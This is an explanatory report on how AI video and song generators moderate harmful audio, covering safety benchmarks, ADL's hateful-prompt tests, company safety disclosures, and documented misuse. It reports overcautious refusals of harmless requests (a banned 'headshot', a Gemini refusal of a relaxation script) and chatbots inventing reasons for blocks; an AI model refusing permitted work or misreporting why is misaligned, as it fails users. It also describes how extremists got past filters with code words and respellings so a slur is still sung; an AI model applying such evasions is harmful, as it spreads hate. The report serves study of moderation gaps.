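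The safeguards on Seedance 2 were far from complete. Of the 7,220 clips that it did produce, the experts judged 52% harmful.

The researchers first tried using three AI models to judge the clips from both picture and sound. By majority vote, the models flagged 49% of the clips, while the experts judged 76% harmful. For LTX-2, the AI judges would have put the unsafe rate at 55% instead of 92%. People who reviewed the disagreements found that the models had missed harm that the picture and sound conveyed together. The experts also had a description of the scene each request was meant to produce, which may have helped them recognise it.

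This gap is much larger than the one between GPT-4 and the volunteers in 2024. The judges, clips and requests all differed, so sound can't explain the whole change. Still, an automatic judge's close agreement with people on silent clips is weak evidence that it can judge clips with sound.

The experts rarely disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.93, compared with 0.65 for the Punjabi annotators who decided whether part of a song was toxic. But the experts had an easier question, whether a clip showed a particular harmful scene, and the researchers had trained them on what would count.

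That narrow question leaves out much of the harm that music can do. All the audio in the requests was synthetic speech, so nobody tested a harmful tune. Under the instructions, a suggestive atmosphere also wasn't enough to make a clip harmful. That rule sensibly keeps experts from flagging every gloomy scene, but cheerful music over a car accident might not count as harmful, even if it mocked the victims.

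A single label also can't show how much the sound contributed. Researchers could measure this by showing the same clip to different groups with its original soundtrack, neutral sound or no sound. If 60% of people found the original harmful but only 20% found the silent version harmful, the soundtrack would account for 40 percentage points. Sound can also reduce the harm, as the kind lyrics did with violent footage in the experiment by Warburton and colleagues.

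### Fifty hateful prompts

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tested products that anyone could use. For ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, analysts gave 50 prompts to four tools between August and October 2025. The prompts included antisemitic myths, extremist symbols and references to mass shootings, some of them in code. ADL (2025) published the results that October:

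| Tool | Prompts refused | Prompts that led to a video |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 1 | 0 | 50 (100%) |
| Hedra Character-3 | 2 | 48 (96%) |
| Veo 3 | 10 | 40 (80%) |
| Sora 2 | 30 | 20 (40%) |

ADL counted every video, including some that didn't match the prompt closely, so these percentages aren't rates of unsafe output. The analysts used no harmless prompts, so the test can't show whether Sora 2 was better at recognising hate or just more cautious. ADL had also given OpenAI some of the prompts after an earlier test of Sora, and Sora 2 refused several of them, so part of its lead may come from fixes for those prompts.

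Two cases show why a transcript can be misleading. One prompt asked for a cartoon child wearing a number that is also the name of an extremist network that exploits children. The prompt didn't ask for sound, but Sora 2 added a line in which the child cheerfully called it the best number ever. A filter that read only this line would miss the reference to the network. Another prompt combined an armed man outside a mosque with a friendly greeting that alludes to a massacre. Three of the tools produced a video, while Sora 2 refused. The greeting looks harmless in a transcript because only the picture reveals what it refers to.

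### What the makers said about their checks

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports a much better result than ADL's. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of Sora 2 designed to follow every request, then graded the videos. In the extremism and hate category, its safety checks blocked 96.8% of the unsafe videos and let through 99.1% of the harmless ones. If the checks had missed 3.2% of the videos from ADL's 50 prompts, about two would have got through instead of 20.

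The two figures measure different things. OpenAI's rate covers only videos that its own grading identified as unsafe, so a video with a coded reference that the grading overlooked wouldn't count as a miss. ADL's analysts used their knowledge of the codes to choose prompts, but they also counted videos that may have been harmless. The true rate for hateful videos could lie well between the two.

The checks also blocked harmless videos about self-harm more often than harmless videos about extremism and hate (5.4% compared with 0.9%). A hopeful video about surviving a suicidal crisis, like the one for Logic's song, would be the kind most at risk of being wrongly blocked.

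OpenAI checked prompts and written descriptions of the scene as well as video frames and audio transcripts. A model trained on the company's policies also reviewed finished videos, so it could in principle have connected a greeting with a gun. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) adds that OpenAI blocked attempts to imitate living artists or existing music. Neither document describes a check on tone of voice or the mood of the music.

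ADL quotes Google policies that forbid people from using Google's tools for hate speech, incitement or violent extremism. These rules cover users' conduct, not how Google checks the soundtrack of a Veo video.

Several of the products have since been discontinued. OpenAI removed Sora 1 for users in the United States in March 2026, TechInformed reports. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the Sora website and app closed on 26 April, and developers' access to the model is due to end on 24 September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page still lists Veo as a model for video with audio, alongside the newer Gemini Omni. Neither ADL nor any of the three benchmarks tested Gemini Omni, so Veo 3's refusal of 10 out of 50 prompts doesn't show how often the newer model would refuse them.

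## What companies disclose about moderating generated audio

OpenAI published figures on how often its checks caught harmful Sora 2 videos and how often they blocked harmless ones. The makers of song generators also write a good deal about safety, but none of their documents discussed below reports a measured result, such as the share of harmful requests that got through. They mostly state rules, such as a ban on hate speech, or describe mechanisms, such as a program that reads lyrics before the model sings them. Users can learn from the rules what a company may punish, and get some idea from the mechanisms of what it could catch, but only measured results show how well any of this works.

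### A voice assistant that was told not to sing

The fullest account of checks on generated sound concerns a voice assistant. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, the new ChatGPT could talk, laugh and sing, Allyn reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *OpenAI releases latest ChatGPT* (2024). By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company had instructed the model not to sing during the limited first release of Advanced Voice Mode and had built filters to detect and block music in the output.

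Both measures were for copyright. They would have stopped a newly invented lullaby, which harms nobody, and they did nothing about a spoken threat.

OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o because hearing such content can be "more evocative or harmful" than reading it. It transcribed the user's spoken request, ran its existing moderation model on the transcript, and blocked the answer if the request was for erotic or violent content. It also checked transcripts of what GPT-4o said and blocked certain severe categories of content. Both checks covered only the words, not how they were spoken, so a polite sentence spoken with menace would pass.

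During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI therefore built a classifier that checked the audio directly, comparing the model's voice with the approved one as it spoke and cutting it off if they didn't match. In the company's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. This was easier than judging tone because OpenAI had recordings of the approved voices to compare with, and no such reference exists for a menacing tone.

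OpenAI also measured whether safety carried over from text to speech. It converted its written safety tests to audio with a synthetic voice and graded transcripts of the answers:

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were not unsafe | 95% | 93% |
| Harmless requests that the model did not refuse | 81% | 82% |

The company concluded that refusals carried over well, a fair conclusion for requests whose harm is in the words. It acknowledged that intonation, emotional tone and background noise might change how the model behaved in real use. A further test found consistent safety behaviour across different voices, including 27 English samples from speakers in many countries. But those samples were chosen to vary the speaker, and Feng and colleagues later found in experiments that some models respond differently when the same request sounds angry or sad.

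Since July 2026, ChatGPT's voice feature has run on GPT-Live, a newer family of models that can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation and can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message, or end the call. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) adds that the models use preset voices, with safeguards against imitating real people. Neither document mentions singing or music, so they don't show whether the 2024 restriction still applies.

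OpenAI tested GPT-Live on synthetic speech and on recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The new models mostly matched or outscored the old ones. OpenAI mentions two declines. The larger was in emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor scored 0.88, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison probably overstates the new models' improvement, because OpenAI built its real-recordings test around cases that the old models had handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on five of the same 100 prompts, but on different ones. A test made only of the first model's failures would give it 0% and the second model 100%, though they are equally safe. OpenAI's selection was clearly much less extreme, since the older model still scored 0.88, but it still favors the newer model.

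It is also unclear how much of this test used audio input. OpenAI says it transcribed the users' recordings before generating the model's answers. If the model worked from those transcripts, the result can't show how it reacts to tone of voice. The model did receive the synthetic prompts as speech. The company's red teamers, who deliberately look for weaknesses, also tried child-like voices and altered audio. OpenAI reports that its fixes held up in later rounds, but gives no counts.

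Google discloses less about a comparable product. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model card for a voice model, lists six kinds of content that Google's safety policies aim to prevent, including hate speech and harassment. It gives scores for following spoken instructions and for reasoning about audio, but none for safety. Google has since released newer audio models.

### Rules and checks for songs

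Suno's *Community Guidelines*, revised on 6 August 2026, ban harassment, hate speech, credible threats, graphic violence, sexually explicit content, and anything that promotes suicide or self-harm, among other things. Because the rule on suicide covers only content that promotes it, a song like Logic's, whose narrator wants to die and then finds help, doesn't break the rule, though it would break a ban on the topic.

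Suno's *Safety Center* describes each kind of harm in one line. "Violence and Hate", for example, covers hate speech, threats and the glorification of violence. A moderator with only that line would struggle to judge the London drill track, which referred to a real shooting. Suno refers users to more detailed policies on what it allows.

The company describes its checks much more vaguely. It says it finds violations through automated systems, user reports and its own staff, and it mentions safeguards "built into the generation process". The description doesn't make clear whether software checks the written lyrics, transcribes the finished song or analyzes the music itself.

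In an older but more specific help page, "Does Suno moderate songs?", Suno warns that a song may not generate if it includes derogatory or defamatory terms, excessive profanity, or the names of well-known artists or other people. This sounds like a check on words before the model generates audio, and it could also block harmless satire about a politician. Suno admits on the same page that its moderation will miss some songs, and it relies on the community to report them.

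At least one of these checks seems to have changed. In August, Suno's chief executive explained in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026) that Suno removes artists' names from requests and redirects the requests towards a description of the music. Google's system refuses such requests instead. Artlist, a company that offers Google's generator, warns on its help page *Lyria 3* that an artist's name or a song title will block the request. Rewriting requests annoys fewer users than refusing them, but a tester who counted only refusals would record a rewritten request as accepted.

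Google gives the longest list of safety measures. Google DeepMind's model card *Lyria 3* (2026) mentions filtering the training data, conditional pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. Conditional pre-training usually means tagging training examples, for instance as good or bad, so that the finished model can generate the good kind. Reinforcement learning here means training the generator to produce songs that people or the critic, presumably another model, score highly.

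Google lists all of these under risks and mitigations, so it evidently used them at least partly for safety. It doesn't disclose what the people and the critic judged. If they judged only lyrics, the generator could have learned to avoid cruel words but still sing kind ones in a sneering tone. Judging whole songs could in principle have taught it to avoid that too.

Specialist teams from outside the development group also tried to make Lyria 3 break the safety policies, but the card includes no results from this work. Google does say that Lyria 3 has better audio fidelity and follows prompts more closely than Lyria 2. Following prompts more closely helps the user with the birthday song, but without good refusals it also helps someone who wants a cruel one.

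Google DeepMind writes on its *Lyria 3* product page that it filters and labels training data to minimise harmful content and "reduce the likelihood of harmful lyrics". It makes no such statement about harmful melodies or delivery.

Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3*, written for developers, describes a filter that checks every prompt, which can contain lyrics, musical directions and up to ten images. After a prompt passes, a program rewrites it and the model plans the song's structure. The service also returns the lyrics as text, so Google could check them before releasing a song. Google Cloud's *Lyria* mentions measures against both the "input and generation" of harmful content, which suggests that Google also checks something after the prompt, but it doesn't specify what.

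Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide* explains how users can specify the mood, the texture of the voice, how the singing should change during the song, and the intensity of each section on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the lyrics and musical directions arrive in the same prompt, a language model could check them for mismatches before any audio is generated. For example, it could detect a request for condolences to flood victims as a jolly circus march. Google doesn't disclose whether its filter checks for such mismatches.

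The companies now also advertise emotional delivery. Google (2026) launched Lyria 3.5 on 29 July, promising more expression and "emotionally nuanced vocals", and a banner above ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* promotes the company's "most emotive model yet". Lyria 3.5 has its own entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so the Lyria 3 card describes the older generator.

ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic voices, updated its rules on 9 October 2026. Its *Music Terms* prohibit users from making or distributing songs that incite violence, promote hate speech, or glorify sexual violence or the exploitation of minors. Users are responsible for reviewing a song before they publish it. In its general policy, the company promises to consider the content's purpose and the surrounding circumstances when it reviews possible violations. This resembles how the judges in the Bikindi case and the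 Oversight Board approached songs, but it doesn't help a filter that has to decide before anybody has used the song.

The same policy counts a failed attempt to break the rules as a violation. Read literally, that would cover a researcher who asks for a hateful song to test whether the system refuses. ElevenLabs may well give researchers permission, but a rule like this could discourage the independent tests that are missing for song generators.

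Other companies have dealt with some of the difficulties that arose in the courts. LANDR, which sells tools to musicians, has a *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* that bans violent, hateful or harassing material "outside of fictional contexts". The voice company Inworld uses the same phrase. The exception allows murder ballads, but a user could also claim that a threatening song about his neighbour is fiction.

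The *Community Guidelines* of BandLab, a music-making platform, allow strong language that is common in certain genres, as long as it doesn't promote harm. BandLab blurs such content and restricts it to adults, so its rule depends on the audience as well as the genre, unlike Music Arena's. Adobe grades depictions of violence by how much gore they contain and how long they dwell on pain. Those criteria suit a film scene but would be hard to apply to a calmly sung threat.

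Even clear rules can be hard to find. Researchers at the University of Chicago read the policies of 14 generative AI tools and found that guidance is often buried in terms of service and support pages.

The table compares the three song services with GPT-4o's voice feature as it was in 2024. "None" and "not described" apply only to the documents discussed here.

| | Suno | Google's Lyria 3 | ElevenLabs' music service | OpenAI's GPT-4o voice |
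|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Hate speech, credible threats, harassment, promotion of self-harm, explicit sexual content, copying | Hateful, violent, sexually explicit or misleading uses, copying | Incitement to violence, hate speech, glorified sexual violence, obscenity, copying | Erotic and violent speech, other content banned in text, copying |
| Points where checks act | Uploads, generation, after reports | Training data, tuning, prompt, output | Review of suspected violations | Training, spoken request, output |
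| Lyrics or spoken words | Compared with existing lyrics; older page mentions banned terms | Copyrighted lyrics blocked; data filtered to reduce harmful lyrics | Distinctive lyrics from existing songs banned in prompts | Transcripts moderated |
| Sound | Uploads compared with existing recordings | Output compared with existing content | Misleading imitation of artists banned | Music blocked; voice compared with approved voices |
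| Appeals | Yes | Abuse reports; appeals not described | Yes | Not described |
| Safety figures | None | None | None | 93% of spoken answers not unsafe |

Everything in the sound row is about copying or identity. None of the four companies describes a check for a mocking tune or a threatening tone of voice.

### Why copying gets more detail than hate

Shulman says Suno screens uploaded audio files and lyrics for copying, with help from companies including Audible Magic and Musixmatch. In his statement, he lists scams, spam, deceptive audio and "other harmful activity", but doesn't mention hate speech or violence.

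ElevenLabs' terms show a similar difference. Users may not enter the name of an artist, songwriter, publisher or record label, the title of a song or album, or a distinctive part of a song's lyrics. A program could check most of these against a list. The terms also ban songs that incite violence, but give no such detail about what the ban covers.

A more detailed disclosure doesn't mean the checks work. Roh and colleagues tested Suno's filter for copied lyrics and found clear gaps, and the company's statement also gives no error rates for copying.

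The companies don't explain why they are more open about copying, but lawsuits are an obvious possible reason. On 31 July 2026 a court in Munich ruled that Suno had infringed copyright, according to The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*. The judges held Suno responsible for the songs it generated and rejected its argument that users' complex prompts made them responsible instead. Suno can still appeal. In the German cases about the chant on Sylt, by contrast, prosecutors investigated the people who sang or gestured.

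Suno published its statement six days after the ruling, but the timing may be a coincidence, and Shulman says Suno has never allowed requests for specific artists. The Next Web notes that Lyria 3.5 blocks almost exactly what the court objected to, though Google hasn't linked these restrictions to the ruling.

Business partners are another reason. Suno is developing its next models with the music industry, and record companies will want to know who checks for copies of their songs. People whom a hateful song might target can't use contract negotiations to ask who checks for hateful content.

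Copying is also easier to check for than hate, because a program can match an upload against a catalogue of recordings. There is no such catalogue of hateful songs, outside a few special cases such as the tunes banned in Germany. A company may say little about its checks for hate because it has no comparably simple process to describe.

The companies may also be withholding details deliberately, since a published list of blocked words would help people avoid them. That is a good reason to keep the list private, but it doesn't explain the missing figures. An overall catch rate would be of little help to someone evading the filter, and OpenAI published such rates for Sora 2. The song companies may not have measured theirs, or they may not like the results, and their documents are consistent with either explanation.

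Google, for instance, could publish the share of its red team's requests that produced a harmful song without revealing any of its rules. Ideally, it would report harm in the lyrics and harm in the sound separately, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for one of them. Suppose a red team makes 450 requests with harmful lyrics and 50 with harmless lyrics but a cruel delivery. If nine of the first group and 20 of the second succeed, the unsafe rate is 5.8% overall, but 2% for lyrics and 40% for delivery.

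### Watermarks and labels

Google adds a watermark called SynthID to all audio from Lyria. An audio watermark is a slight change to the signal that people can't hear but a matching detector can find. Lyria also supports C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin (Gupta and Miyara, 2026, *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models*). In August, Shulman announced that Suno would adopt new watermarking and fingerprinting technology within weeks. Fingerprinting doesn't change the recording. It creates a short summary of the sound that a platform can compare with a database to recognise copies.

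These tools help establish where a recording came from. Like a detector of synthetic speech, they can't show whether the recording is harmful. A threat that someone sang into a phone would also carry no watermark.

Labeling songs as AI-generated also does little to narrow the search for harmful ones. According to The Next Web, the streaming service Deezer receives around 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. If one in 1,000 were harmful, a moderator would have to find 90 harmful songs among 90,000 with the same label. The label is more useful against fraud, which is a larger problem for Deezer. AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of listening there, but up to 85% of the streams of those tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

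Knowing a song's origin helps once someone has judged it harmful. A platform can use a watermark to identify which company to notify, and that company may be able to identify the account if it keeps records. The platform can also use a fingerprint to find other copies, but this can spread mistakes. In the drill case, Meta's automatic matching extended a mistaken removal to many other posts.

Knowing that audio is AI-generated matters most when the harm comes from deception. If a recording seems to show a real politician singing a racist song, a reliable AI label makes it much less damaging. A label doesn't help a boy whose classmates share a generated song about his stammer, because they already know it is AI-generated.

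Much of the duty to label falls on users. ElevenLabs may mark its output but doesn't promise to, and it warns that its marks don't satisfy a user's legal duty to disclose. Anyone who puts a song on a streaming service has to follow that service's labelling rules. Shulman thinks artists and platforms should decide what to disclose. These arrangements suit musicians who want to be open about their methods, but someone who makes a song to frighten an ex-partner has little reason to follow them. Users of a downloaded model such as ACE-Step 1.5 can also skip any marks a company's service would have added.

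Keeping songs on one platform limits their spread more directly. In October 2025 the song generator Udio settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal Music Group. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reports that the agreement requires subscribers' songs to stay in Udio's app, which angered subscribers who could no longer download them. The restriction is meant to protect copyright, but it also lets Udio take down a harmful song before copies spread elsewhere, unless someone has already recorded it as it played.

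## Reports of misuse and of wrongly blocked songs

Company documents describe what a song generator's checks are supposed to stop. Most of what we know about songs that got past them comes from people who monitor extremist forums. They began reporting hateful AI songs in June 2024. We have much less evidence about harmless songs that the checks blocked, and the best study of such mistakes covers text and images.

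### Hateful songs made with Suno and Udio

ADL's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* describes 12 songs made with Suno that ADL's researchers found on the forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms, on the messaging service Telegram and on Suno itself. One praised the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. Another used the anti-foreigner slogan that young Germans had chanted on Sylt. A third was a "love song" that alluded to burning down a federal building.

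Suno refused openly violent or hateful requests, so some users replaced a slur with a code word that other extremists would recognise. Others changed the spelling so that the lyrics looked harmless but the singer still pronounced the slur. One presented a racist slogan as the name of an innocent product. Roh and colleagues suspected that altered spellings could get past hate-speech filters but didn't test this, and these songs show that it happened in practice.

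ADL calls what it found a "vast library", but 12 examples are too few to confirm that. It recommended that Suno make users' prompts public to help outsiders decode the lyrics, though anyone could also learn the tricks from them. Neither Suno nor its partner Microsoft replied to ADL.

ActiveFence, which sells moderation services to online platforms, had published similar findings earlier that month. *AI music generators allegedly used to create hateful songs* (Wiggers, 2024) reports that the company saw a jump after March in discussions of how to misuse song generators, and that some people were publishing guides. Inside Telecom's *AI Music Tools Pushing Further Hate* mentions songs that called for mass violence or glorified sexual violence against women. Udio responded that it doesn't allow hate speech, and Suno didn't comment.

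ActiveFence sells protection against such misuse and promotes its report on the same website, so it benefits if customers are worried. Its observation may still be right, but the jump it reports is in discussion of songs, not in the number of songs or listeners, and some increase was likely while the tools were new.

For *Melodies of Malice*, Lopes (2024) read threads on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where users had written thousands of posts about making propaganda songs. They shared recordings, criticised each other's work and helped beginners with rhymes and style prompts. The songs were in at least five languages. Users often set the same hateful lyrics to several genres, from country to classical, and sorted the results so that listeners could choose a style they liked. A detector that had learned to associate hate with one genre would miss many of these versions.

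Few of the users wrote their own lyrics, and most got them from chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unless the users added the hateful parts afterwards, the chatbots' safety tuning had failed before anyone generated the music.

Lopes also found that the song generators' checks blocked requests and led to bans for repeated violations, and that users often tried several platforms before one produced the song they wanted. He recommends that companies share what they learn about workarounds, because a user refused by one generator can try another.

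His evidence about reach is weaker. One user thought coordinated clicking could put a song in front of more than 50,000 people, but this was a hope rather than a measured figure. Lopes also cites Guardian reporting that Suno songs in Facebook groups may have contributed to far-right violence in Britain in the summer of 2024. Those who took part would have seen plenty of other material, so how much the songs contributed is unknown.

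### The case that the problem was small

Pieslak, a professor at the City College of New York who specialises in the culture of extremist movements, responded to ADL in *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism*. The piece appeared on the blog of VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism. Pieslak accepted that ADL's concerns were legitimate but judged Suno "fairly adept" at stopping violent and hateful lyrics.

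He also found little interest in the songs. Stormfront, a long-running white-nationalist forum, had two threads about AI music, in which a total of four people posted. On Suno, a song whose title openly defended Hitler had 158 plays.

Pieslak doubted that organised groups would ever adopt such music. Their songs matter to followers partly because a fellow believer wrote and sang them, and a machine's parody can't replace that. He had seen no AI-generated jihadist music and thought a group caught using it would look illegitimate to its supporters.

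ADL and Pieslak mostly agree about the facts. Both say Suno blocked open hate but let coded lyrics through, and they discuss some of the same songs. They disagree about what matters. ADL treats a hateful song as a failure that Suno should fix, however few people hear it, while Pieslak asks whether the songs spread or help a movement.

Their judgements of the filter are also compatible. Many people would call a filter that blocks 95% of hateful attempts fairly good, but a user who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one hateful song past it. Forum users who learn from each other's failures would probably succeed more often.

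Pieslak and Lopes differ on one factual question, how many people were involved. A count of four people on Stormfront is weak evidence about 4chan, where Lopes found thousands of posts. The 158 plays don't include copies on other sites, and a search for openly hateful titles will miss songs with coded ones. But a few enthusiasts can write many posts, and anonymity makes the posters hard to count. Pieslak's conclusion seems reasonable for organised extremism in 2024, but his figures are too narrow to show that interest was small everywhere.

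Streaming services carried hateful music before song generators existed. According to Music Business Worldwide's *$125m-backed Suno is being used to make racist and antisemitic music*, the ADL found 40 white supremacist artists on Spotify in 2022. Generators make such songs cheaper to produce and let people without musical skill make them, but even perfect filters on every generator would not remove the older recordings.

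### A Dutch hit against asylum centres

The AI-generated political song "Wij zeggen nee, nee, nee, tegen een AZC" ("We say no, no, no to an asylum centre") came out on 9 October 2025 and was near the top of the Dutch charts that year. Its maker, who calls himself JW "Broken Veteran", said he couldn't sing but could write poems, and AI supplied the voice. In 2024, Pieslak thought AI music didn't yet carry much weight with general audiences.

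The song reached number 5 in the Dutch Single Top 100 and number 2 among the most-streamed songs on Spotify in the Netherlands, with over 200,000 streams a day. *Three AI-generated songs top Spotify and Billboard charts* (Down, 2025) reports that it also topped Spotify's global viral chart. That chart tracks which songs are spreading, not which have the most plays, so topping it did not make the song the most popular in the world.

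Students in Amsterdam then organised a counter-campaign, which Ad Valvas' *Students beat AI song with Sophie Straat* describes. They asked people to stream "Vrijheid, Gelijkheid, Zusterschap" ("Freedom, Equality, Sisterhood") by the singer Sophie Straat, and the song took first place. Some critics called this market manipulation. A few supporters played the song on mute for hours before they learned that muted streams don't count.

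The anti-asylum song disappeared from Spotify and YouTube on 11 or 12 November (reports differ). Its maker denied removing it and suspected a hacker. Spotify said that DistroKid, a company that delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, had withdrawn it. That would explain why the song vanished from several services at once, and it would fit the maker's denial without any hacking. Spotify had earlier refused to remove the song, saying that it didn't break the platform's rules.

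Dutch media called the lyrics far-right and xenophobic. The maker regarded his work as protest music and said he objected only to people who disrupt the country, not to foreigners in general. Olivia Jaeggi, who started the counter-campaign, told Ad Valvas that she wouldn't call it a protest song, because good protest music also calls for connection. That definition seems too narrow, since many protest songs are purely angry. A Dutch lawyer thought the song was just within the law because its lyrics were vague and didn't target a clearly defined group.

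Automated judgements of the song also varied. The OECD's *AI-Generated Anti-Asylum Song Sparks Outcry in the Netherlands* is an entry in a database where software labels news about AI. The software labelled six of seven articles about the song as reports of harm that had already happened, and the seventh as background, on the grounds that it showed no resulting harm. The software processed journalists' descriptions, not the song itself, so its labels partly reflect how strongly each journalist condemned the song.

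A developer would have trouble turning this case into a training example. Opposing a new asylum centre is an ordinary political position, and refusing every such song would favour one side. The Dutch Council for Refugees replied with an AI-generated song praising a diverse Netherlands, and a rule based on topic would have to treat the two songs alike. But the first song also has a line about people who "don't belong here", which targets people rather than the centre. A developer could tune a model to respond to such lines, then check whether it responds the same way when the insult targets the song's supporters instead of asylum seekers.

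### War songs and jihadist content in 2026

In October 2026 news outlets in several countries reported on AI-generated songs that supported Russia's war against Ukraine. Many of the reports go back to a New York Times article of 2 October by Steven Lee Myers, which IsraelInfo's *ИИ в российских руках наводнил мир «военно-патриотическим» музыкальным хламом* summarises. News outlets widely repeated a figure of 981 songs, which 24 Канал's *Россия заваливает стриминги ИИ-песнями с антиукраинской пропагандой и прославлением войны* (2026) describes as the work of Russian war propaganda.

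The figure comes from Terrecon, a Ukrainian non-profit. Martinoli (2026) explains in *Saundtrek ruske propagande na striming servisima* that Terrecon collected 3,725 recordings from YouTube, SoundCloud and Suno, and judged that 981 of them showed signs of AI generation and had pro-Russian content. The true total could be much higher, since this counts only the recordings that one organisation found. And some of the 981 may not be AI-generated, because detectors and human listeners both make mistakes.

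The figure also doesn't show that the Russian state made the songs, since enthusiasts and paid propagandists can produce very similar recordings. One of the best known, a rock ode to artillery systems, came from a user in a settlement near Tyumen and gained more than two million views on YouTube in two years. A Russian state-linked institute has said it supports more than 350 artistic projects about the war, but that number isn't a count of AI songs.

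The army ode's two million views far exceed the 158 plays that Pieslak found, so AI-made propaganda can reach a large audience. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an ode to a country's own army has a much larger potential audience than a song in praise of Hitler.

24 Канал reports that moderation programs react to individual banned words and miss the overall meaning. If so, they would have particular trouble with a song such as "A Soldier's Daughter", which romanticises the invading army's losses. A sad ballad about a bereaved child can be written without banned words, and much of its effect comes from the listener's sympathy. It is unclear whether a generator should refuse such a song, since most countries have songs that mourn their own soldiers.

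The same tools have served both sides of the war in Ukraine. Sounding Out!, a blog about sound studies, says Russia used Ukrainian-language AI songs in 2023 to disrupt mobilisation. It also describes a pro-Ukrainian hoax that presented the singer Ani Lorak as a supporter of the Ukrainian army, which could have got her into trouble in Russia. The blog counts this as satire and protest, but the hoax deceived people about a real person, and a developer might reasonably object to it whichever side it helped.

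Jihadist supporters have also taken up generative AI since Pieslak wrote. ISD's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) describes low-quality AI content that younger supporters make by adapting popular formats, such as dance videos and cartoon versions of official propaganda. This partly supports Pieslak's expectation that any such use would come from hobbyists rather than the groups themselves.

The evidence for AI-generated jihadist chants is weaker. The formats ISD names are mainly visual. In *Understanding How AI Fuels the Creation and Spread of Extremist Music*, Lopes includes nasheeds, a kind of Islamic chant, among the songs he found on 4chan. But the far right gathers there, so some may have been mockery. Many nasheeds are purely devotional, so a filter that treated the style as a sign of terrorism would block ordinary religious music.

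Governments can block AI songs too. Meduza's *Russia’s media regulator blocks viral AI-generated song ‘You’re My Scumbag’* (2026) reports that a viral song by DJ NARODNII became unavailable on Russian streaming services in October 2026 at the request of Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. The federal youth agency had demanded restrictions a few weeks earlier. Such blocks would make poor training labels, as would the removals of drill tracks at the London police's request.

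### Complaints about wrongly blocked requests

University of Chicago researchers Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied moderation from the user's side. For *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, they read the policies of 14 generative AI tools and analysed complaints on Reddit.

Gao and colleagues chose tools for generating text and images, so their study covers no dedicated song generator. The tools include Claude, Midjourney, Adobe Firefly, ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT and Gemini can also produce sound, and Gemini now offers Google's song generator, but the researchers didn't examine those functions. They collected the policies in late 2024.

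Twelve of the 14 tools made users responsible for what they generated, but only five clearly explained how to appeal outside the courts. Most of those appeals were for suspended accounts, so a user whose picture or poem was blocked usually had no way to contest the decision. If song generators follow the same pattern, a musician could appeal a ban but not the refusal of one verse.

For the second part, the researchers searched seven Reddit communities, covering six tools, for words such as "censor" and "ban". They found 5,185 posts, of which 1,123 were relevant. They analysed a random sample of 130 relevant posts, along with 3,839 comments.

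Users described many cases where the tools blocked pornography, scams and hate speech, and some were grateful. But users of five of the six tools complained about blocks on harmless requests. One user asked for a portrait and found that the photographer's term "headshot" was banned. Another asked for pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter blocked one of the four pictures. Another was refused a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman, though a wedding between two other comic-book heroes was allowed.

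Users of all six tools said that moderation ignored the purpose of creative work, including horror stories, medieval battles, romance and jokes. Songwriters would presumably have the same problem with murder ballads and break-up songs. In the complaint most relevant to audio, a Gemini user asked for a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps. Gemini refused on the grounds that this could be dangerous and should be left to a professional.

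Mistakes also affected what people tried next. One user received so many warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool. Another waited five months to recover an account. When users asked a chatbot why something was blocked, it often made up a reason, because a separate filter had made the decision. The University of Chicago highlights users' suggestion that companies replace some blocks with warnings. Warnings could work for swearing in a song, but they would do little to deter someone who wants to threaten a neighbour.

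These are users' own accounts, which Gao and colleagues usually couldn't check. A user may describe a request as harmless even though it broke the rules. Some of the blandness that users complained about came from the models' training rather than their filters. There appears to be no comparable study of songs, so we don't know whether musicians are blocked more or less often than illustrators.

### Why collected examples can't give a failure rate

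Calculating an unsafe rate requires the number of harmful requests as well as the number that succeeded. People who make hateful songs share their successes and have little reason to post refusals. Users who complain on Reddit describe ordinary requests that were blocked, but people rarely post about ordinary requests that worked.

This can make the safer of two generators look worse. Suppose generator A receives 1,000 hateful requests and lets 10% through, while generator B receives 100,000 and lets 1% through. A produces 100 hateful songs and B produces 1,000. If researchers find one song in ten, they will have 10 examples from A and 100 from B, although A's filter misses hateful requests ten times as often. Suno appears in these reports more often than Udio, but that may only be because more people use it.

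Each of the figures in this table lacks something that a rate would need:

| Figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 songs (ADL) | Hateful songs described in one report | Requests that Suno refused |
| 158 plays (Pieslak) | Plays of one song on Suno | Other songs, and copies elsewhere |
| 981 songs (Martinoli) | Songs that Terrecon selected from its own collection | Songs it didn't collect, and refused requests |
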